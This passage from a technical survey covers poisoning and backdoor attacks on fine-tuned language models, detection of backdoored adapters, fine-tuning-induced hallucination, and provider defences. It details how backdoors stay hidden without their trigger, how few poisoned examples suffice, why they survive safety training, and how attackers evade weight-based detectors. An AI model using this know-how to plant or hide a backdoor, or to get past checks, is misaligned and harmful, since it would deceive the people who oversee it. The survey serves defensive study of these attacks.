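The backdoor was weaker than the open attack, which had reached 91.8% with the same 100 harmful examples, but much stronger than an open attack with refusals mixed in. When Qi and colleagues combined the 100 harmful examples, without the phrase, with 100 refusals, the harmfulness rate was only 23.0%. In that mixture, half the data trains the model to answer harmful requests and the other half trains it to refuse them. Adding the phrase to the harmful examples lets the model fit both halves by answering when the phrase is present and refusing when it is absent. A provider that adds its own refusals to every customer's file could therefore make a backdoor harder to find, because those refusals also train the model to refuse when the trigger is missing.

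Filtering the answers with OpenAI's moderation tool would have caught few of the harmful ones. The tool flagged 7.3% of the answers to triggered requests, while the GPT-4 judge gave 63.3% the top score for harmfulness.

### The number of poisoned examples or their share

An attacker who controls the whole training file can poison as much of it as they like. The amount matters more when the attacker is one of many contributors, such as a contractor who supplies part of an honest company's data. If success depended on the share of poisoned examples, large files would offer some protection.

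In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning backdoors on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The training files for Llama held between 1,000 and 100,000 examples of three types: ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger and had compliant answers. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether the fine-tuned model complied with new harmful requests.

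The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, a hundredfold increase in the amount of clean data made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples. The reason is hard to establish because OpenAI does not publish its training method.

The clearest figures come from a targeted backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer English questions in German. Whether the fine-tuning file held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest file and 0.09% of the largest. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen examples from the largest file would have a 40% chance of seeing none of the 90.

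Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results, where *S* is the attack success rate, *n* the size of the file and *p* the number of poisoned examples:

*S* = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*p*).

As *p* grows, the outer exponent shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches 1, however large *n* is. The formula puts the 80% mark at about 32 poisoned examples in a file of 1,000 and 37 in a file of 100,000. Both are below the measured 50 to 90, so the formula is a better guide to the trend than to the number of examples an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

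The learning rate had a larger effect than the size of the file. With 1,000 examples, raising OpenAI's learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

The Llama experiments always used equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples, so the results do not separate the effects of the two. The refusals help the model tell prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

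A backdoor can be precise. One of the Llama models, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it. When the requests contained a phrase that resembled the trigger, it still refused 93%. Its score on easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples instead lowered the score to 50%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning rather than the backdoor, so measuring accuracy would not have helped anyone find the backdoor.

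The same team found a similar pattern in pre-training, where 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger.

### Keeping the behaviour hidden

Li and colleagues found it easier to plant bad behaviour than to confine it to the trigger. They trained five small models as computer agents on data in which half the examples taught a malicious command. All five produced the command in every test with the trigger. Without the trigger, the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, produced it in 5% of tests, while the other four produced it in 70% to 100%, often enough to fail almost any check.

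When about a sixth of the training data was poisoned, the smallest model produced the command in 90% of triggered tests and in no untriggered ones. The backdoor worked less well in the two aligned models. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct produced the command in 70% of triggered tests but also in 35% of untriggered ones, and Qwen3 4B Instruct produced it in 15% of triggered tests and in no untriggered ones. Li and colleagues changed every weight in these experiments because LoRA had not reliably planted the backdoor in models this small.

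LoRA did work in another test by Li and colleagues, which imitated a public site for sharing adapters. They combined a backdoored adapter with a clean one trained to answer everyday questions. In Qwen3 4B Instruct, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell only from 73.4% to 72.5%, while the refusal rate on 99 harmful requests fell from about 98% to about 10%. They do not report how often the combined model refused the same requests without the trigger. The test shows that such an adapter can remove refusals while preserving ordinary skills, but not that it removes them only when the trigger is present.

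### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A provider that suspects a backdoor could give the model more safety training. Li and colleagues tried this on five models with a harmful backdoor, training them on 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. The table gives the share of 50 test requests that each model did not refuse, before and after the extra training. "Base" means the model had only been pre-trained.

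| Model | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 82% → 88% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 56% → 6% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3 4B base | 64% → 72% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B base | 96% → 100% | 10% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B base | 84% → 86% | 78% → 70% |

With 50 requests, each answer is worth 2 percentage points, so the rise from 82% to 88% is three answers and may be noise. More importantly, the rate did not fall. In the survey's later experiments, the same attack on Qwen3 4B Instruct reached only 4% and 8% before any repair, so the repair's apparent success on that model may only reflect a backdoor that was never stable.

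The 3B Llama base model showed no trigger effect because it stopped refusing any requests, with or without the trigger. Li and colleagues again scored answers by checking for refusal phrases, so some of the answers counted as compliant may have been nonsense.

The failures probably occur because the extra examples contain harmful requests without the trigger, which a model with a well-hidden backdoor already refuses. The loss on these examples is therefore close to zero from the start, so training on them does little to change how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

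Corrective examples worked better when they directly contradicted the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that switched to German when triggered and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. The examples did not contain the trigger, but the researchers knew which behaviour to suppress, whereas a provider would have to guess.

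Extensive training on clean data can also largely remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's training, the attack success rate eventually fell to almost zero, but only after up to 100,000 clean examples.

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, needed far fewer examples to weaken a targeted backdoor in an adapter that classified film reviews. Further training on 5,000 clean reviews cut the attack success rate from 100% to 9.8%, compared with 4.6% for a model without a backdoor. Accuracy fell from 96.9% to 93.9%. A method that also blends in some of the original model's weights cut the attack success rate to 7.2% and left accuracy at 96.1%. Training on preferences between pairs of answers removed the backdoor completely but cut accuracy to 64.6%. All three methods require clean data for the customer's own task, which a provider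 may not have.

Backdoors may be harder to remove from larger models. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models from Anthropic's Claude family. Compression can also weaken a backdoor, as it did in the one-bit experiment described in a later section.

### Looking for backdoors in the weights

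A fine-tuning provider holds every customer's weights, so it can examine them for backdoors without knowing the trigger or running the model. Sun and colleagues built PEFTGuard, a classifier that does this for adapters.

The detection method first multiplies the adapter's two thin matrices, B and A, for each part of the model that the adapter changes. The product has the same shape whatever the adapter's rank, so one classifier can handle adapters of different ranks. For Llama 2-7B, with two adapted matrices in each of 32 layers, the result is a stack of 64 grids, each with 4,096 × 4,096 numbers. A convolutional layer, which summarises small patches of a grid, shrinks this stack. A small neural network then labels the adapter clean or backdoored.

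PEFTGuard is a classifier that learns to tell backdoored adapters from clean ones using labelled examples, so Sun and colleagues trained 13,300 adapters of both kinds for a public benchmark. On Llama 2-7B, it labelled between 98.3% and 100% of new adapters correctly when its training data included the same type of attack. Its accuracy was still 97% with only 100 training adapters, which a provider could easily produce for itself.

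The classifier was much worse at detecting unfamiliar attacks. Sun and colleagues trained it on one of four attack types and tested it on each of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, where guessing would get 50%. Training on three types and averaging several classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%, but a provider cannot be sure that the next attack will resemble any it has collected.

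A classifier may also fail on adapters trained with a different method. One trained on ordinary LoRA adapters scored 50% on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, and consistently gave clean adapters higher suspicion scores than backdoored ones. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters scored 100%. Backdoors evidently leave different traces in the two kinds of adapter. A provider would also need a new classifier for each base model whose matrices have a different shape.

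Much simpler measurements may be enough in some cases. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reduces each adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 19 summary numbers, and simple measures of the size of the BA products separated all the backdoored adapters from the clean ones. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models using the geometry of the weight changes, but leaves for future work the case of attackers who adapt to the detector. Size alone is a questionable signal, because a clean adapter can also become large if a customer trains it for longer or at a higher learning rate. Dong and colleagues tried weight analysis, prompt scanning and retraining on their own backdoored adapters and found that none was fully effective.

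Even a very accurate detector would raise many false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 adapters contain a backdoor, and the detector catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the clean adapters. The provider then has about 110 adapters to investigate, of which about 100 are clean.

An attacker can also train a copy of the detector and adjust the adapter's weights to evade it. When Sun and colleagues tested this, small adjustments evaded PEFTGuard 16% of the time and left the backdoor almost intact. Larger ones evaded it 65% of the time but cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to 79%. The strongest attack always escaped detection, and the backdoor still worked 46% of the time, with almost no loss of normal accuracy. Sun and colleagues regard the drop in success rate as a considerable loss for the attacker, but a backdoor that works nearly half the time could still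 do a lot of damage. These adjustments require direct control of the weights, so a fine-tuning customer would have to get the same effect through the training data, which Sun and colleagues did not test.

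## Hallucination: training on facts the model does not know

If a customer fine-tunes a model on facts it did not learn in pre-training, the model may start to get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. This damage is usually unintentional, and it can happen without a backdoor or weakened refusals. For example, a company could cause it by training a model on its product catalogue, which is full of names the model has never seen.

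### The first experiments

To study this effect, researchers need to know which facts a model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked the pre-trained version of Google's PaLM 2-S short questions, such as where a person was born, based on the public database Wikidata. They collected 170 answers to each question using ten different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct, and as highly known if the model's top answer was correct with every prompt. Two further categories covered the facts in between.

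They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions at a time, varied the share of unknown facts, and tested it on different questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. With more training it memorised the unknown facts too, and its accuracy fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

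accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*,

where *K* and *U* are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the file. If half the file is unknown, learning that half should cost about 4.2 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

The average understates the damage because it includes many questions the model could never have answered. When the file contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

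*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) argues that when a model struggles to learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions (those it cannot answer), it can still lower its training loss by learning what those answers usually look like. It then gives the same kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions. In one test, the target answer to every unfamiliar multiple-choice question in the training data was B or C. The fine-tuned Llama 2-7B still favoured the right letter on familiar questions, but its answers drifted towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

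When Kang and colleagues used "I don't know" as the target answer for unfamiliar training questions, the model likewise gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions, familiarity made no difference to how often the model gave that answer. A training file that pairs unfamiliar questions with confident answers therefore trains the model to guess confidently.

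### Separating new facts from old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. They sorted facts by the 2024 method and kept only the highly known and unknown ones. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on held-out highly known facts.

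The model learned the question format within an epoch or two, and its accuracy on the held-back facts reached 93%. That accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. There was no such fall when the file contained no new facts, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-back facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
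| Full fine-tuning, no new facts in the file | – | 95.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

With LoRA, removing the adapter brings the old facts back, but the customised model still forgets many of them.

Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ended with about 85% to 86% accuracy on the held-back facts, compared with 95% to 97% without new facts. The loss was greater for facts that a model knew less firmly. In the small model, accuracy on facts that it had answered correctly with only some prompts fell from about 64% to 43%. The 15-point figure may therefore be too low for real users, who ask about many such facts. However, Kaplan and colleagues trained until the model had memorised nearly all the new facts, which takes far more epochs than most customers would pay for.

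### Why new facts displace old ones

Kaplan and colleagues compare three possible causes:

- **Limited capacity:** the model has room for only so many facts, and new ones push out old ones.
- **Behaviour cloning:** every training example rewards giving an answer, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows.
- **Local interference:** the model represents similar names in similar ways, so a change to one fact disturbs its neighbours.

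To separate these explanations, they taught the model the countries of made-up places. Some places had names recombined from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million facts, performance on held-back facts fell by 39 points for the realistic names but by no more than 4 for the identifiers. If capacity were the problem, a million identifiers should have caused a similar drop.

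They also replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with random ones and trained on 10,000 facts of each type. Similarity here is the average cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of the made-up names and those of real cities.

| Made-up name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-back facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
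| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Suppose the network stores each fact by linking a vector *k* for its subject to a vector *u* for its answer. Training on a new fact, with subject *j* and answer *a*, changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject *h* by roughly

η · [*u*_y · (*u*_a − *ū*)] · (*k*_j · *k*_h),

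where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. The model forgets where Milan is once Greece outscores Italy. An identifier has much less in common with Milan, so learning its country has little effect. The theory predicts which kinds of new fact will do more damage, but not how much.

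The case against behaviour cloning is weaker than the case against limited capacity. Kaplan and colleagues assume that a learned habit of answering would do the same damage whatever the names looked like, but it might spread mainly to similar-looking questions. They also tested only facts the model knew well, while behaviour cloning mostly concerns questions the model cannot answer.

For those questions, there is good evidence that behaviour matters. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on real conversation data, keeping the numbers of answers and refusals fixed at 1,777 and 302 and changing only which factual claims the answers contained. After training on claims the base model could recall, the model declined to write 214 of 500 biographies, and a fact-check supported 51.8% of its claims. After training on claims it could not recall, it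 declined only 4, and the fact-check supported 39.1%. The second set of training answers contained fewer claims, which may account for some of the difference. Interference (losing facts the model knew) and learned guessing (inventing facts it never knew) probably both occur, since they cause different errors.

### When a whole type of fact is new

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that a few new facts can do severe damage if the model knows nothing else of that type. Their Biography-Reasoning dataset describes 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They first taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people through further pre-training. Half of those 2,000 supplied known facts for fine-tuning, and the other half supplied test questions. The remaining 1,000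 people supplied the unknown facts.

When all the facts of one type were unknown, accuracy on that type fell by more than half compared with a model fine-tuned only on known facts. Accuracy also fell on the other types and on real Wikidata questions. When the file also contained known facts of the same type, accuracy fell slowly until unknown facts made up most of that type, but without those known facts, even a small number of unknown ones did severe damage. Some of this loss may come from the model having no practice at recalling that type of fact.

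This happened after only three epochs, so stopping early may not protect every customer. Gekhman and colleagues spread the unknown facts evenly across question types, so every mixed file still contained known examples of each type. A staff directory could be more harmful than those files if everyone in it is unknown to the model.

Dang and colleagues link the damage to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects the next one. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model gave less weight to the person's name when it began its answer, and accuracy fell. The rest of the question then has more influence, which could lead to a plausible answer about the wrong person. A penalty on changes to the attention layers' output prevented much of the damage. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to the names fell even further under this penalty while accuracy improved,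 so weaker attention to names cannot be the whole explanation.

The damage spread mainly through shared wording. When Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts in one reasoning task, accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on tasks with similar wording and by 6 to 7 points on tasks with different wording. Similarity in meaning made much less difference. This fits the finding by Kaplan and colleagues that similar names interfere with each other.

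The order of the training data also matters. When known facts made up 20% of the file and came last, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples into the rest of the file worked less well, but putting even 5% known facts at the end helped.

### Two remedies and their costs

Customers who want a certain style or format and do not need the model to learn new facts can freeze some of its weights. In the small Qwen model, training only the attention layers prevented most of the forgetting because the model learned almost none of the new facts. It also learned the task slightly less well, reaching 94.6% accuracy on the known training facts, compared to 99.0% for full fine-tuning. Training only the feed-forward layers, the other main part of the network, caused as much forgetting as full fine-tuning.

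It is unclear which weights to freeze in larger models. Kaplan and colleagues write that in the 7- and 8-billion-weight models, training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting, and only training a single matrix within it did. But the table they refer to shows both methods working about equally well. A provider would have to test this on its own base model.

Self-distillation is for customers who do want the model to learn new facts. Kaplan and colleagues train the model on known facts for one epoch, save a frozen copy as a "teacher", and then train on the full file with a modified loss:

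L = L_task + λ · KL(teacher ‖ student).

The KL term penalizes the model in training, the "student", as its next-token probabilities move away from the teacher's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The student learned nearly all the new facts and lost only about 2 points on old ones. Penalties on weight changes were much less effective. In the memory model, this is because they restrict all changes alike, while the KL term restricts the changes in answer scores that cause forgetting.

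The provider has to run the teacher alongside the student during training, which takes extra memory and computing time. A larger λ protects old facts better but slows the learning of new ones. If the teacher is a copy saved before the model has learned the task, it holds back that learning, but a copy saved later has already begun to forget.

The evidence from ordinary instruction data is weaker. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples for five epochs. Its accuracy on facts it had known well started at about 82% and ended at 79.5% with standard training, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the fall from 82% is about six answers. Standard training had also reached 86.9% after three epochs, higher than either remedy's final score, so stopping there would have worked just as well. Attention-only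 training scored lower on an instruction-following test, at 47.2% compared with 50.5%.

### Measuring factual answers with TriviaQA

Closed-book question answering tests what a model can answer from its weights alone, without documents or a search engine. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020). *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) combines 95,000 question-and-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts with supporting documents to test reading comprehension. One common closed-book test uses the same pairs without the documents.

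*Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) describes a typical set-up, in which the prompt contains 32 example questions with answers, followed by the test question. A program cuts the model's answer at the first line break, comma or full stop, and accepts it only if it exactly matches the expected answer, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation. Exact matching can reject correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers to their own Wikidata questions and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases and 4 were more or less specific than the expected answer.

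Accuracy alone does not distinguish between a model that admits it does not know and one that makes something up. It also counts a fact the model never knew in the same way as one it has forgotten, so researchers need to test the model before and after fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues show how misleading accuracy can be. They trained one model on a half-unknown file as usual, and another on the same file with "I don't know" as the answer to every unknown question. Their figures after 50 epochs give these shares of all test questions:

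| Training answers for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The first model is more accurate by 4.4 points, but the second gives about a third as many false answers. The second is the better choice if the harm from a false answer is more than about a ninth of the benefit from a correct one.

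Common benchmarks mostly ignore this difference. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) instead reports both how many questions a model answers and how often it is wrong. The TriviaQA scores that Liu and colleagues report after one-bit compression, covered in a later section, also need to be read with this difference in mind.

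Refusals can also inflate a score. Becker and colleagues used a measure that treats a refusal as fully accurate. When they removed from the training answers the claims that the base model could not recall, the model's score on biographies rose from 34.1 to 76.4. Its refusals also rose, from 4 to 252 out of 500, and the number of supported claims it made fell by about half. The answers it did give became more accurate, but by much less than the rise in score.

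### Whether this is a security threat

The main evidence for a security threat comes from medicine, where researchers have deliberately trained models to give false advice. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service with the default settings, once on ordinary answers and once on harmful ones with plausible justifications. They used 1,000 summaries of hospital notes for training and 200 for testing.

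| Advice from GPT-4o | Ordinary answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Recommends a dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Recommends an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

A general medical exam would probably not have revealed the change. Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on three public benchmarks for each type of advice, and eight of the nine scores differed by less than 4 points. The ninth was 6.5 points lower after harmful training. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a similar result by Alber and colleagues, who replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

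The attacker could be a supplier. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that clinical researchers often build on models that others have trained, because pre-training is expensive. A hospital that adopts such a model may not know what data it was trained on. A contractor who supplies only part of the data would find the attack harder. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the effect grew with the share of harmful answers, and for some advice it levelled off only when they made up about 75% of the file. The backdoors in the previous section needed far fewer poisoned examples, probably because a trigger keeps them from competing with the clean ones.

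In this deliberate attack, the medical model learned the false advice in its training file, whereas the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues studied affects facts that the file never mentions. An attacker could in principle use forgetting for sabotage, since a file of invented place names contains nothing harmful for a filter to find. But the attacker would have little control over which facts the model lost, and Kaplan and colleagues did not test forgetting as an attack.

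The argument against calling hallucination a security threat is that most of the damage is accidental. A customer adds new facts because it wants the model to know them, and its own users get the wrong answers. The customer therefore has good reason to fix the problem, and better training methods would help it more than a search for attackers. *Generative AI and health misinformation* also separates unintentional errors from deliberate manipulation.

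A malicious customer may not need fine-tuning. When Yang and colleagues put harmful instructions in a hidden prompt, GPT-4o recommended the vaccine in only 6.5% of cases, fewer than after fine-tuning. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, for medical tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, malicious instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing concern than poisoned training data. Fine-tuning is more useful to an attacker who supplies the model or its data but does not control the prompt.

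We can therefore call this a security threat when someone deliberately trains in false claims that other people will rely on, and a quality problem when a customer's new facts do accidental damage. A provider may struggle to tell the two apart. It can test whether the base model already knows a claim, but a new product's specifications and a lie about a drug could both test as unknown. Asking the fine-tuned model the same question several times may not help either, because a model that has learned a false claim well will tend to repeat it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that checks based on agreement between answers can miss consistent errors.

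## What providers check and how well repairs work

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in August 2023, added checks over time, and is now closing the service. Thousands of organisations used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* describes two systems that screened training data at launch, the Moderation API, which classifies harmful text, and a system based on GPT-4. It describes no test of the finished model. Despite the screening, Qi and colleagues used the service in 2023 to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on openly harmful examples.

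OpenAI now also tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and help with illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories fell short. No category covers factual accuracy as such, so a model that has forgotten facts could still pass. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

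### The end of OpenAI's service

The company is closing the service in three steps, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out:

| Date | Who loses the ability to create training jobs |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run fine-tuning |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

Existing customised models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the retirement date for customised versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. Its July 2026 list gave no retirement date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini, so customised versions of those models could stay in use long after training ends.

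The closure notice gives no reason. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers by saying that its newest models need less fine-tuning. OpenAI did not link the closure to safety in the notice or the email.

Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning through its Azure cloud service, documents the same two checks. It first screens the training data. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which types of harm caused the failure and does not charge for the job. After training, it tests the model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. The main difference between the two companies' descriptions is that OpenAI lists its test categories, while Microsoft describes its data check in more detail.

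Neither description of the finished-model test gives the precision of the weights, so a customer can't tell whether the provider tested the same quantized copy that users will receive. Some adapters pass an audit at full precision but fail once quantized, as a later section explains.

### What the checks can miss

Screening works best when the harm is visible in individual examples. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (May 2026) that data passing content inspection can still remove refusals from the OpenAI models that customers can tune.

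Testing the finished model should catch many such cases, but not a well-hidden backdoor. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that the training data used to create a backdoor can also look harmless. Data filters, model tests and filters on live answers can all miss such an attack if each checks only one item at a time.

Harm can also fall outside the categories that a provider checks. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o through Azure to advise against COVID-19 vaccines. A file of plausible medical advice may contain no hate, violence or other content that a general filter screens for.

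Chance also affects test results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models to see whether safety scores stay the same when only the random seed changes, or when the model samples its answers again. If the scores vary, a model near the threshold may pass on one run and fail on another.

Suppose a provider tests a model with 100 requests in each of 13 categories and blocks it if it fails more than five in any category. A model with a long-run failure rate of 6% in one category is over the limit, but it would still pass that category 44% of the time. A model with a long-run failure rate of 3% in every category is within the limit, but if the results are independent, it would pass all 13 only a third of the time. More test requests per category would reduce both errors.

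### Why a defence needs two scores

A provider that cannot rely on checks alone can harden the base model before any customer trains it, constrain the customer's training, or repair the finished model. Compressing only the delta may also weaken an attack (see the next section).

Huang and colleagues set two goals for any such defence. The model should remain safe after the customer's training (resistance), and it should do the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defence (stability). A provider could easily achieve resistance alone by ignoring the customer's data and returning the original model. Providers also can't detect an attack from task accuracy alone. When Huang and colleagues mixed more harmful examples into a file of film reviews, the model became more harmful, but its accuracy on the reviews barely changed.

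Results for Llama 2-7B Chat show why both scores matter. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, trained it to write database queries from ordinary, harmless examples and then compared several defences:

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Database task score | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 14.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4% | 99.4 | – |
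| Vaccine | 14.6% | 99.4 | 1.09 |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| BackdoorAlign | 6.9% | 91.5 | 0.21 |
| Single-example patch | 0.0% | 99.4 | 0.02 |

Lisa mixes safety examples into the customer's training. BackdoorAlign adds safety examples that carry the provider's secret trigger, using a backdoor to protect refusals. Both made the model safer but lowered its task score by 5 to 8 points. Judged on harm alone, the original model is better than both, although it can hardly do the customer's task.

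Defences are hard to compare across papers. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) reviewed 24 of them in *SafeTuneBed* and found that over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence used. Their toolkit, also called SafeTuneBed, runs different defences on the same tasks, with the same share of harmful data and the same scoring. They demonstrated it on Llama 2-7B Chat with seven tasks, using clean files and files in which 5% or 30% of the examples were harmful.

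With 30% harmful data mixed into Alpaca, the defence Lisa had an attack success rate of 18.6%, compared with 38.5% for ordinary LoRA training. On clean files, Lisa did worse than LoRA and Vaccine, with rates of up to 39% across the tasks, while theirs stayed between 12% and 25%. Honest customers far outnumber attackers on most services, so a defence that weakens refusals after training on clean data could do more harm than good.

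Hossain and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, a method that Qi and colleagues had found to produce both false positives and false negatives. Hossain's team measured usefulness with MMLU and MT-Bench, on which the methods differed little. Both test general ability, and the database example shows that a model can keep its general ability and still do worse at the customer's task.

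### Hardening the model before training

Vaccine changes the original alignment step, so the provider runs it once and every tenant's model starts from the hardened base. It builds on an experiment in which Huang and colleagues recorded the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, for a set of safety examples before and after a customer's training. The representations moved further as the share of harmful data grew.

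Vaccine tries to make refusals survive such movement. In outline, its objective is

min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_safety(θ, ε) ],

where θ is the weights, ε is an artificial disturbance to the internal representations, and ρ limits its size. The inner step finds the disturbance that raises the loss on the safety examples the most. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the safe answer anyway.

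Vaccine protects against light attacks better than heavy ones. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the attack success rate rose more slowly with Vaccine than with ordinary LoRA training when few examples were harmful, but the two rates were close once 30% of the examples were harmful. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) tried a stronger attack, training for 20 epochs on 300 examples that were all harmful. The success rate was 86% to 89% with Vaccine and 96% to 97% without it. One likely reason is that Vaccine hardens the model only against disturbances up to size ρ, which a customer's training can exceed.

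Zhang and colleagues argue that Vaccine's disturbances inevitably make the model less useful. Their own figures support this only weakly, showing no loss on the database task and a drop of 0.7 points on MMLU.

### Constraining the customer's training

Adaptive regularization, which Goel and colleagues published in February 2026, acts while the customer's model is in training. It combines the ordinary fine-tuning loss with a penalty for moving away from the original aligned model:

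L = (1 − β) · L_task + β · L_KL.

L_KL is the kind of penalty that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts, but its weight β is not fixed here. It changes during training according to a risk score *s* between 0 and 1:

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · *s*.

For example, if β can range from 0.1 to 0.9, a batch with a risk score of 0 trains the model almost normally, with 90% of the weight on the task. A batch with a risk score of 1 has only 10% of the weight on the task, so training mostly pushes the model to keep behaving like the original.

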